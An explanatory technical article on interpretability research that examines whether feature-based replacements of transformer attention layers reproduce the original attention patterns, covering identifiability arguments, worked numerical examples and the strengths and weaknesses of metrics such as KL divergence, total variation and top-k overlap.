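# Testing whether feature-level replacements of transformer attention reproduce the original attention patterns

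## Attention patterns and the features that replace attention

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internal activity, as well as its behaviour, to explain how it computes its outputs. Much of the work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers move information between the words of a text. They also produce attention patterns, tables of weights that record how much each position draws on the positions before it.

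Attention layers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers have built substitutes for them out of features, which are units meant to represent one recognisable property each. Researchers can compare both the outputs and the attention patterns of a substitute with those of the original layer. Comparing outputs is routine, but a comparison of attention patterns is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on where the substitute's pattern came from.

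### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream as a shared communication channel whose content after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Two kinds of layer write to it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, and attention carries information from one position to another.

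An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add up their results. Stack the residual-stream vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix X. A head multiplies X by three weight matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value:

Q = X W_Q,  K = X W_K,  V = X W_V

Take the query at position i and the key at position j. Their dot product, divided by √d, is the attention score, where d is the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128). A high score means that the head should draw heavily on position j when it computes its result for position i. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the row's total. A model that predicts the next token lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so later ones get no weight. The resulting table is the attention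 pattern A:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = A V W_O

Each row of A is a probability distribution over the positions that one query may attend to. The head averages the value vectors using these probabilities as weights, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back into the residual stream.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that these formulas separate into two parts. W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product, the QK circuit, which sets the scores and therefore determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O also act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what information moves once the head attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this separation in small models, where some heads attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep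 … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit writes the same thing whichever position attends to "keep".

A multiple-choice question shows why the QK circuit can matter more than the OV circuit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. Suppose, to simplify, that one head at the final position selects the answer, and that its scores for the three options are 1, 3 and 1. Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax gives weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the score of C rises to 3, the weight on B falls to about 0.47, although the score of B has not changed. An explanation of the weight on B therefore has to cover A and C too.

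The OV circuit of this imaginary head copies the letter of whichever option the head attends to. Whatever the earlier layers have computed about 1945 affects the answer through the attention scores. A complete account of the OV circuit that took the attention pattern as given would explain how the letter B got to the end of the prompt, but not why the letter was B.

### Features and transcoders

Neurons make poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers have mostly moved to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in a model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the behaviour tied to it. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in activation space.

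To find such directions, researchers train a sparse dictionary: a wide layer with many more units than the activations have dimensions, and a penalty that keeps most units silent on any given token. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the same activations it reads. A transcoder reads the input of a layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can stand in for the computation in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this form:

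z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true output of the MLP, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The features were about as interpretable as those of a sparse autoencoder. In a blind comparison on one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, raters found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

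All of this concerned MLP layers. To trace a path from one token to another, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the original attention heads. They took the weight a head puts on the source token from the original model and multiplied it by the effect of that token's content, passed through the head's OV circuit, on the later feature. (They call this weight an "attention score", though their formula uses it as a post-softmax weight.)

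Later systems were larger but still left attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves how such transcoders divide their features among layers, but still replaces only the MLP blocks. The transcoders for Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also read MLP inputs and predict MLP outputs.

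The usual checks on these systems measure outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between how closely a transcoder reconstructs its layer's output and how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the transcoders are in place. An attention layer allows a further check because it computes a table of weights over tokens before producing its output, and this table can be compared directly with the one from a replacement.

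### Why replace attention at all

Researchers can sometimes understand attention heads by studying them and their original attention patterns directly, without a replacement. For example, they have identified induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. When "Harry" appears again after an earlier "Harry Potter", these heads attend to "Potter" and copy it.

Multiple-choice answering has proved harder. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied it in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and identified a small set of heads and MLPs responsible for the answers. Some of these, called "correct letter" heads, had queries and keys that seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". This explanation was accurate to some extent on ordinary questions, but it accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers randomised the answer labels.

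He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite work by Krzyzanowski and colleagues that left more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2 uninterpreted. That failure alone does not show that the heads have no simple function. He, Wang and colleagues favour an explanation called attention superposition, in which one unit of attention behaviour may be spread over several heads, while one head serves several units. They point to heads with mixed duties, such as the "successor heads" that turn Monday into Tuesday and also handle acronyms and copying. They also note that features found in the outputs of attention layers often draw on several heads.

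If superposition is common, a single head's attention pattern can be misleading. Its attention to option B might help select the answer, or it might serve an unrelated job the head does on the same tokens. A replacement with many more heads or features could in principle give each job its own unit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

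### Freezing the pattern

A good deal of circuit research makes progress without explaining attention by treating the attention patterns as fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The second run does not compute the softmax, so in a model with only attention layers, and with layer normalisation also set aside, the output is a linear function of the tokens.

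Ameisen and colleagues apply this technique to full-sized models. For each prompt, they build a version of the network with transcoder features in place of MLPs, correction terms for the transcoders' errors, and attention patterns frozen at their original values. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple weight, and they can draw all the influences as a graph. When they instead run the transcoders as a free-standing model, the attention layers recompute their patterns from residual streams that contain transcoder errors, so the patterns can drift. Since the attention weights are the original ones, any drift would reflect the quality of the MLP replacement.

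On the World War II question, the graph with frozen patterns leads back from the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show why the model attended there rather than to 1776. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation leaves their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and they suspect that prompts of this sort are common. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the same question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and steered features that mark an option as correct.

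### Where a replacement gets its pattern

For the pattern test, the most important difference between attention replacements is where their attention patterns come from. There are four possible sources, and a match with the original pattern means something different for each.

Some replacements reuse the original attention patterns, so they pass the test by construction. These include graphs built on frozen attention and the multitoken transcoders that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*, whose features move between tokens along weighted combinations of the original heads' patterns. If the original head put 0.79 on option B, the frozen copy does too, and this agreement doesn't explain why the head attended there. Inherited patterns can still be used to study what information moves, but their match with the original shouldn't be counted as a result.

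A second approach trains entirely new heads to reproduce the layer's output. Lorsa (He and colleagues) and an earlier "attention replacement layer" (Jermyn and colleagues) both work this way. The new heads compute their own queries, keys and patterns, and the main term of the training loss measures only the gap between their combined output and that of the original layer. Since nothing pushes the new patterns towards the old ones, a match is evidence that training has found a similar way of selecting tokens. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the new heads may have found a different way to produce the same output, or may have separated functions that the original heads combined. It is also unclear which patterns to compare when there are thousands of new heads and only a dozen or so original ones.

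Features can also be trained to reproduce the pattern itself. In the "QK diagonalization" of Jermyn and colleagues, one encoder turns the queries of an original head into features and another does the same for its keys. Matching pairs of features contribute to the score, and training penalises the difference between the resulting pattern and the original. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* likewise trains dictionaries for keys and queries to reconstruct the pattern. Because the pattern test is the training objective here, a good result on fresh text shows that the training worked and that these features are enough to compute where the head attends. It doesn't show whether the original weights rely on the same features, or whether a person can read them. On the multiple-choice question, ideally a pair such as "an answer is due" on the query side and "this option is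 correct" on the key side would account for most of B's lead, but hundreds of unreadable pairs could produce the same 0.79. A poor result clearly shows that the features do not explain the pattern.

The remaining approach splits the original weights into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) does this for the query and key matrices of a toy model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does it for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces. If the pieces add up to the original matrices, using all of them necessarily reproduces the original attention pattern. The test becomes informative when someone keeps only the pieces judged important for a given input, which averaged about 205 per token in the four-layer model. If a head still put 0.79 of its attention on option B with only those pieces,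 they would be enough to account for the choice.

The method of Kamath and colleagues sits awkwardly among these, because it replaces no weights at all. It writes the residual stream at the query position i and the key position j as sums of features and expands the original score into pairs:

score(i, j) = Σ a_f(i) a_g(j) · (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) + bias and error terms

The sum runs over every feature f at the query and every feature g at the key. Here a is how active a feature is, v is its direction, and W_QK is the combined query-key matrix (with the division by √d folded in). Because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss, the total equals the true score however bad the features are. Agreement with the original is therefore guaranteed here too, and the useful measure is how much of the score falls on pairs that a person can understand. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, the expansion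 explains scores but does not directly explain the attention pattern, which depends on how each score compares with the others. A full account of why the head attended to 1945 also needs the pairs that kept the scores of 1776 and 1865 low.

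## Why equal outputs do not imply equal attention patterns

Replacements such as Lorsa learn only from the output of an attention layer. In general, many different attention patterns can produce the same output, so a replacement with perfect outputs doesn't have to attend where the original does.

### Counting the free directions

Take one query that may attend to n positions, and write its row of the attention pattern as a₁, …, aₙ. The row affects the model only through the weighted sum of the value vectors,

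o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

so two rows with the same sum are interchangeable. If δ is the difference between two rows, they give the same output whenever

Σ δⱼvⱼ = 0 and Σ δⱼ = 0

Keeping the output fixed imposes d linear equations on an attention row, one for each entry of a value vector. The row must also sum to one, which adds another equation. With n unknowns, at least n − d − 1 independent directions remain in which the row can change without affecting the output. For 256 positions and value vectors of length 64, that is at least 191 directions.

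*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) first set out this argument, using BERT, an early language model whose tokens attend both backwards and forwards. The paper also addresses the constraint that attention weights can't be negative. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so every weight can decrease slightly, and a small enough step in any free direction still gives a valid row of attention weights.

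How far the attention weights can move without changing the output depends on the head. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the other weights are already close to zero, and most steps soon push one of them below zero. Such a head therefore has less freedom than the count alone would indicate, unless the value at that position is a mixture of the other values. The count also depends on the query's position. In a model whose tokens attend only backwards, n is small at the start of a text, and with d = 64 the formula does not guarantee any freedom before position 66.

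### Three tokens, two patterns, one output

Suppose three tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A "spread" attention row divides its weight between the first two tokens, and a "focused" row puts almost all of its weight on the third.

| Row | Weights | Output | Output if the third value were (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.49, 0.49) |
| Focused | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.01) |

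The outputs are identical, although 96% of the attention has moved. A reader might infer from the spread row that the head combines two tokens, and from the focused row that it copies a third. Raising the third token's score by about 7.8 is enough to change the spread row into the focused one.

Setting the third value to zero makes the two outputs differ by a factor of 49, even though the attention rows are unchanged. Whether two patterns are interchangeable therefore depends on the values they are applied to.

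With n = 3 and d = 2, the formula n − d − 1 gives zero, yet a free direction exists because the three values lie on a single line rather than varying in two dimensions. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, expect something similar in trained models, because words that occur together tend to have related meanings and hence related vectors. If so, real heads have more free directions than the minimum given by the formula.

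### Attempts to recover a unique pattern

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts from each row of the attention pattern the component that the values cancel and that therefore has no effect on the output. They compared it with raw attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as passages got longer. In the middle layers, effective attention lacked raw attention's large peak at the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment.

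*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) checked this on five language-understanding datasets. The separator lost its prominence on most of them, but the special token at the start of each BERT input did not, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues suggested. Vertical stripes in attention maps mostly come from attention to these marker tokens. On one dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 11.5%.

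Effective attention is useful for seeing which weights matter, but comparing it can't show whether a replacement reproduces the original attention pattern. Effective attention equals (AV)V⁺, where A is the attention pattern, V is the matrix of values and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has). A enters this formula only through the head's output AV, so two patterns over the same values have the same effective attention exactly when they have the same output. Comparing effective attention is therefore another way of comparing outputs.

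Effective weights can also be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant whose rows still sum to one, but its weights can be negative too, contrary to the paper's claim. For three tokens with the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, the paper's projection turns the attention row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

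A more serious objection is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative patterns. As Bhardwaj and colleagues pointed out, the original argument starts from a finished pattern and ignores the queries and keys that generated it. If queries and keys have length 64, every row of the score table is a linear combination of the same 64 rows, so the table has rank at most 64. The head can produce an alternative pattern only if that pattern is the softmax of such a table.

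One test of this used a one-layer classifier trained on film reviews. It covered reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, with 1,000 alternative attention patterns for each review that preserved the head's output. All of these patterns required score tables of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This is good evidence that most alternatives are unreachable, but Bhardwaj and colleagues built theirs from random combinations of the free directions, and random tables nearly always have full rank. A rough count suggests that reachable alternatives exist too. If the keys stay fixed and one query varies, there are 64 numbers to choose and 64 output entries to preserve, so usually no freedom is left. If the keys can also vary, a rank-64 score table for a 128-token text has 12,288 adjustable numbers, more than the 8,192 output entries to preserve. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only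 that smaller keys make the weights "more identifiable", not that the weights are unique.

The limit applies to the original head, but a replacement with new queries and keys, and often more heads, can produce patterns that the original could not.

A replacement is still restricted because it must use the same weights on every text. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that if two layers of softmax heads produce exactly the same outputs on every possible input sequence, they must use the same score matrices, apart from heads that cancel or that share a matrix and can be merged. The proof uses sequences of three tokens and shifts one token by an adjustable amount t. Each head's attention to the shifted token then follows the curve eˢᵗ / (2 + eˢᵗ), where s depends on the head's score matrix, and curves with different s cannot cancel each other.

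Outputs can in principle determine attention patterns if they agree exactly on unlimited inputs. In practice, replacements match the original's outputs only approximately and on ordinary text, and many aren't built from standard softmax heads. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that their attention patterns match the original's.

### Near-zero values and trades between heads

Some attention goes to tokens that contribute almost nothing to the output. A head with little information to move often attends to an attention sink, usually the first token of the text. If the sink and a comma both have value vectors close to zero, the head can shift attention from one to the other with hardly any change in its output. Sun and Marasović cite Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the length of the weighted value vectors and found that separators and punctuation contribute little despite the attention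 they receive.

A replacement that learns its own values can match the original output with an even wider range of attention patterns. Suppose the original head puts attention weight 0.4 on a token with value v and 0.6 on a sink with value zero. A new head that puts 0.8 on the token, now with value v/2, and 0.2 on the sink produces the same output, 0.4v.

Different head contributions can also produce the same layer output, because the layer adds them together. An ordinary layer with fixed weights leaves little room for this. In BERT's base version, for example, the 12 heads have 64 value dimensions each, which together match the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If the combined output matrix is invertible, the layer's output determines what each head contributed. Equal outputs no longer imply equal head contributions when the value and output weights are new, or when thousands of heads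 write to the same stream.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) gives an example in which different attention patterns produce exactly the same summed output. One head attends only to the latest token and applies a matrix A₁ to it, while another attends only to the previous token and applies A₂. The sum of their outputs stays the same for every pair of tokens if the first head instead puts weights (2/3, 1/3) on the latest and previous tokens and applies 2A₁ − A₂, while the second uses weights (1/3, 2/3) and applies 2A₂ − A₁.

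The example is compatible with the uniqueness theorem because these heads attend by position alone. The theorem applies only when inputs vary freely, but the part of the input that encodes position never changes in this example.

When Yüksel and colleagues trained models on this kind of task, the heads consistently settled on sparse patterns that didn't overlap, even though the mixed patterns would have worked equally well. Training may therefore favour some of the many patterns that fit. This gives some hope that a replacement will find the original's patterns, but the evidence comes from one-layer models trained on synthetic sequences. When the groups of relevant positions overlapped, several sparse solutions were possible, and the starting weights could influence which one the model learned.

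### Three levels of output matching

So far, "equal outputs" has referred to the vector that a head or layer outputs. Researchers also compare models further downstream, where more information about the attention pattern has been lost.

**Layer-output error** measures the squared difference between what the replacement and the original layer write to the residual stream. If it is zero at every position, the rest of the model receives the same input and makes the same predictions. It does not detect changes in the attention pattern whose effects cancel out when the values are combined, or changes in which heads produce which parts of the output. It also weights all directions in the residual stream equally, although a small error in the direction that separates "B" from "C" can affect predictions more than a large error in a direction that later layers do not use.

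**KL divergence** compares the two models' full probability distributions over the next token. For original probabilities p and replacement probabilities q, it is Σ p log(p/q), summed over the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It does not measure internal differences that later layers ignore or correct. In the World War II question, a replacement might attend to the wrong option but still predict B because a later layer corrects the error.

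*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that a change in attention output need not change the prediction. It is hard to say how much of such a change is lost before the prediction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, puts the share of activation directions with no effect on outputs at 86–94%. A KL test would miss an error confined to those directions. But a random perturbation would still have, on average, 6–14% of its squared length in directions that do affect the output, so the paper goes too far when it infers that behavioural tests would miss almost any perturbation.

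**Cross-entropy**, the usual training loss of a language model, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It ignores the probabilities of all other tokens and does not compare the replacement's predictions with the original model's. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at two positions, and the replacement gives it 0.8 at one and 0.3125 at the other. Both have an average cross-entropy of 0.693, although their predictions differ at both positions.

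If a replacement reproduces the original layer outputs, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is zero, and if the KL divergence is zero, their cross-entropies are equal. Neither implication holds in reverse, so matching cross-entropy is the weakest of the three tests. Even matching layer outputs, the strongest test, does not show that the attention patterns match.

### From pattern error to output error

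The relationship between patterns and outputs is much tighter in the other direction. If two rows a and a′ are close and use the same values, their outputs must be close too. The proof measures the gap between the rows by the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, or simply the share of attention that has moved. Let C be the length of the longest value vector. Then

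‖o − o′‖ = ‖Σ (aⱼ − a′ⱼ)vⱼ‖
≤ Σ |aⱼ − a′ⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖
≤ C Σ |aⱼ − a′ⱼ|
= 2C · TV(a, a′)

The first inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The next replaces each length with the largest one. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) states this bound for heads that keep only their k largest weights to save computation, but the proof works for any two rows.

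They also derive an exact formula for that case, and it has a general form:

o′ − o = TV(a, a′) × (average value gained − average value lost)

Here "gained" positions are those whose weight rose and "lost" positions are those whose weight fell, with each counted in proportion to its change. The averages lie within the range of the values, so the output error can't exceed TV times the largest distance between any two values. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses the same geometric fact.

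The formula explains the three-token example. Moving from the spread row to the focused row shifts 0.96 of the attention from two tokens whose average value is (0.5, 0.5) to a third token with that same value, so the output does not change. If the third token's value is (0, 0) instead, the outputs differ by 0.96 × (0.5, 0.5), a vector of length 0.68. The simple bound is 1.92 and the distance-based bound is 1.36, so both are loose here.

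A pattern can also keep most of its attention and still lose the information the head was moving. *SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a row from work on video generation with 0.6 of its attention on a sink, 0.2 on another token and 0.1 on a third. A rule that keeps the largest weights until they reach 60% of the total would keep only the sink, so the share of attention retained is a poor measure of how much information survives.

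All these bounds assume that both rows use the same values. A replacement with its own values v′ adds an error of Σ a′ⱼ(vⱼ − v′ⱼ), which can be as large as the biggest difference between an original value and its substitute. Even a perfect match in patterns then does not guarantee a similar output, so the pattern and the output have to be checked separately. Checking a whole layer's output also requires accounting for the output matrices and summing over the heads.

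### How averages hide the important tokens

Researchers normally report each kind of output error as an average over many tokens, so a replacement can also fail badly at a few positions without raising the average much.

A common summary of output error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. Suppose the original output has variance 1 across 1,000 positions, and the replacement's squared error is 0.001 at 990 of them and 1 at the other ten. The fraction unexplained is then about 0.011, so the replacement explains almost 99% of the variance even though it does no better at those ten positions than always predicting the average output.

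A replacement may well fail where the choice of position matters most. When a head attends to a sink, or to several tokens with similar values, many attention patterns give nearly the right output. If such cases are common, a replacement can remove most of its loss by handling them and still fail when a head has to choose between answer options. The values at A, B and C have to carry different letters, so attending to the wrong position changes the output.

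In the World War II question, a replacement could give each option a weight of one third instead of the original 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the value vectors for the letters are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error at this position is about 0.31, which averages to 0.0003 over 1,000 positions with no other errors. But the replacement can no longer select an answer, which was the head's only function.

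Cross-entropy has the same weakness. If the probability of B falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss at that token rises by about 1.1, but the average over 1,000 tokens rises by only 0.0011. A more revealing test would measure errors separately for queries whose candidate positions have very different values, since attending to the wrong position changes the output for those queries.

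## Metrics for comparing attention patterns

For a given query, p is its attention row in the original head and q is its row in the replacement, over the same positions. Every common metric turns p and q into a single number. The metrics weight errors differently, so the choice of metric can change which of two replacements counts as closer to the original.

### Distances between two rows

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between two models' predictions has a direct counterpart for attention rows:

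KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on which attention row comes first. Forward KL, with the original first, mainly penalises attention that the replacement misses. If the original puts 0.08 of its attention on a token, and the replacement puts 0.0001 there and spreads the rest over the other positions in proportion to their original weights, forward KL is about 0.46 nats (using the natural logarithm). Reverse KL, with the replacement first, is about 0.08 nats. The two values swap if the original puts 0.0001 on the token and the replacement puts 0.08 there. Some key and query transcoders are trained with KL as a loss.

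Forward KL is infinite if q is zero anywhere that p is not, which happens when a replacement drops small weights altogether. The usual remedy is to set a minimum weight. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used a minimum of 10⁻⁹ when fitting fixed patterns to trained heads. With that minimum, missing a weight of 0.08 adds about 1.46 nats. With a minimum of 10⁻⁶ it adds 0.90, so the KL of such a replacement partly reflects an arbitrary setting.

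The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the problem by comparing each row with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and always finite. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693) in nats and 1 in bits, so published figures should state their unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses nats for next-token predictions. Because of this maximum, JSD can't distinguish a replacement that attends to the neighbour of the right token from one that attends to something unrelated. The other metrics here don't account for how near or similar two tokens are either.

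Total variation (TV), ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of attention that has moved. A change of 0.08 counts the same whether it reduces a large weight or removes a small one. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) generates programs that predict where heads attend and scores them by intersection over union. For non-negative weights, this is usually calculated by taking the smaller and larger of the two weights at each position, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. On a single row, the result equals (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), so both metrics rank reconstructions in the same order.

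Squared error, Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², runs from 0 to 2 per row and penalises mismatches in diffuse attention much less than total variation does. If the original spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and the replacement spreads it evenly over 100 different ones, the total variation is 1, the worst possible, but the squared error is only 0.02. Normalised squared error divides by either the squared length of the original rows or their variance around an average pattern, and these two versions can give very different results for the same head.

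Cosine similarity, Σ pⱼqⱼ / (‖p‖‖q‖), lies between 0 and 1 for attention weights. It is close to 1 whenever the same position dominates both rows, however the remaining weight is distributed.

Top-k overlap is the share of the original's k most attended positions that are also in the replacement's top k. It ignores how large the weights are. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) therefore reports it alongside "regret", the original attention weight lost by choosing the replacement's favourite position instead of the original's:

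regret = max pⱼ − p at the position where q is largest

Simplified versions of two heads, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, both had a top-3 overlap of about 75% on the same dataset. Their regret differed more than tenfold, from 0.006 for the Llama head to 0.068 for the Gemma head, but the overlap does not show this difference.

### Why errors in the scores are a poor guide

Attention scores come straight from the queries and keys and can be compared directly. The usual measure is the mean of (sⱼ − ŝⱼ)², where s is an original score and ŝ its reconstruction. This error has no upper limit and can be a very poor measure of how well the reconstruction reproduces the attention pattern.

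Mean squared error on attention scores can be a poor measure of how well a reconstruction reproduces the attention pattern. Suppose four scores are 5, 3, −10 and −20. The softmax gives the first two positions weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the others less than a millionth each. Swapping the last two scores gives an error of 50 but leaves the pattern practically the same, while swapping the first two gives an error of only 2 but moves 76% of the attention from the first position to the second. Adding 10 to every score in a row gives an error of 100 without changing the pattern. Low scores can vary widely from token to token, and a method that minimises score error uses capacity to fit this variation even though the softmax removes it.

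KL can be written in terms of score errors, which shows what it leaves out. With Δⱼ = ŝⱼ − sⱼ,

KL(p‖q) = ln(Σ pⱼ e^Δⱼ) − Σ pⱼΔⱼ ≈ ½ Varₚ(Δ)

where Varₚ is the variance of the score errors, with each position counted in proportion to its original attention. The approximation holds for small errors. A constant shift has no variance and drops out, and a position with almost no attention hardly counts unless its reconstructed score is far too high.

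Score error is still informative if it is small at every position. If no score is off by more than ε, no attention weight changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1. A small average error does not guarantee this. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* trains its simplified heads on normalised score error but evaluates them by their attention patterns on held-out prompts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) likewise checks the attention pattern separately, even though its reconstruction error for the query, key and value weights is below 4% in every layer of GPT-2 Small.

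### A worked example with a sink

Disagreement between the metrics is most troublesome when a head puts most of its attention on a sink. Suppose the true row is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), where the first entry is the sink. Reconstruction A gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and reconstruction B gives (0.80, 0.16, 0.04). The last column of the table shows the scores for a row that puts all its attention on the sink.

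| Metric | A | B | Sink only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.104 | 0.037 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| JSD, in nats | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared error | 0.0114 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Top-1 agreement | yes | yes | yes |
| Total variation without the sink | 0.30 | 0 | undefined |

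KL and JSD rank B above A, while total variation, squared error and cosine similarity rank A above B. Total variation and squared error do not distinguish B from the row that does not depend on the text, and cosine similarity ranks that row above B.

Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one shows which reconstruction better matches the true split between the two ordinary tokens. The true row and B both become (0.8, 0.2), while A becomes (0.5, 0.5). *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) uses the same operation to train a model to match the attention of a teacher whose input also includes the reference solution. It drops the positions that appear only in the teacher's input and rescales the rest, which preserves the ratios between the weights on the shared positions.

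Forward KL splits neatly into the error in the sink's share and the error among the other tokens:

KL(p‖q) = KL(sink against everything else) + (1 − p_sink) × KL(rescaled rows)

For A this is 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.193, and for B it is 0.037 + 0. KL ranks the two in the same order as the rescaled comparison, but less than a fifth of A's KL comes from its failure to favor one token over the other. The factor (1 − p_sink) is useful when averaging over many rows. If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on the sink, only 0.001 is left for the other tokens, and rescaling would turn tiny fluctuations in that remainder into large errors.

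B also has an error that doesn't show up when the sink is excluded. If the sink's value vector is zero, B's output has the right direction but twice the correct length. If the other tokens' value vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the output error is 0.082 for B and 0.071 for A. A fair comparison of sink-heavy heads needs both the sink's share and the rescaled row, reported separately.

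Another way to discount sinks is to multiply each difference in attention by the length of the token's value vector. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, studied models whose queries attend to only some of the earlier tokens, and proved a bound that supports this idea up to a point. If a head drops a share δ of its attention and rescales the rest, then

output error ≤ δ × (longest dropped value + length of the new output)

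The second term is there because dropping a token raises the weights on all the others, even if the dropped value is zero. Weighting by value length misses this effect. It also ignores direction, so moving attention between two tokens with nearly identical values still counts as a large error. In the example, with a zero-valued sink, the weighted differences add up to 0.08 for A and 0.10 for B, so A scores better. Removing the sink and rescaling the rows first makes B match the original exactly.

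### Averaging over rows, heads and lengths

An attention pattern has one row for each query, and rows that are easy to match can dominate a metric's average. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so every metric gives a perfect score on the first row. Top-3 overlap is perfect on the first three rows however bad the replacement is, because those queries have at most three tokens to attend to. Short texts have a larger share of such rows, which inflates the replacement's average score.

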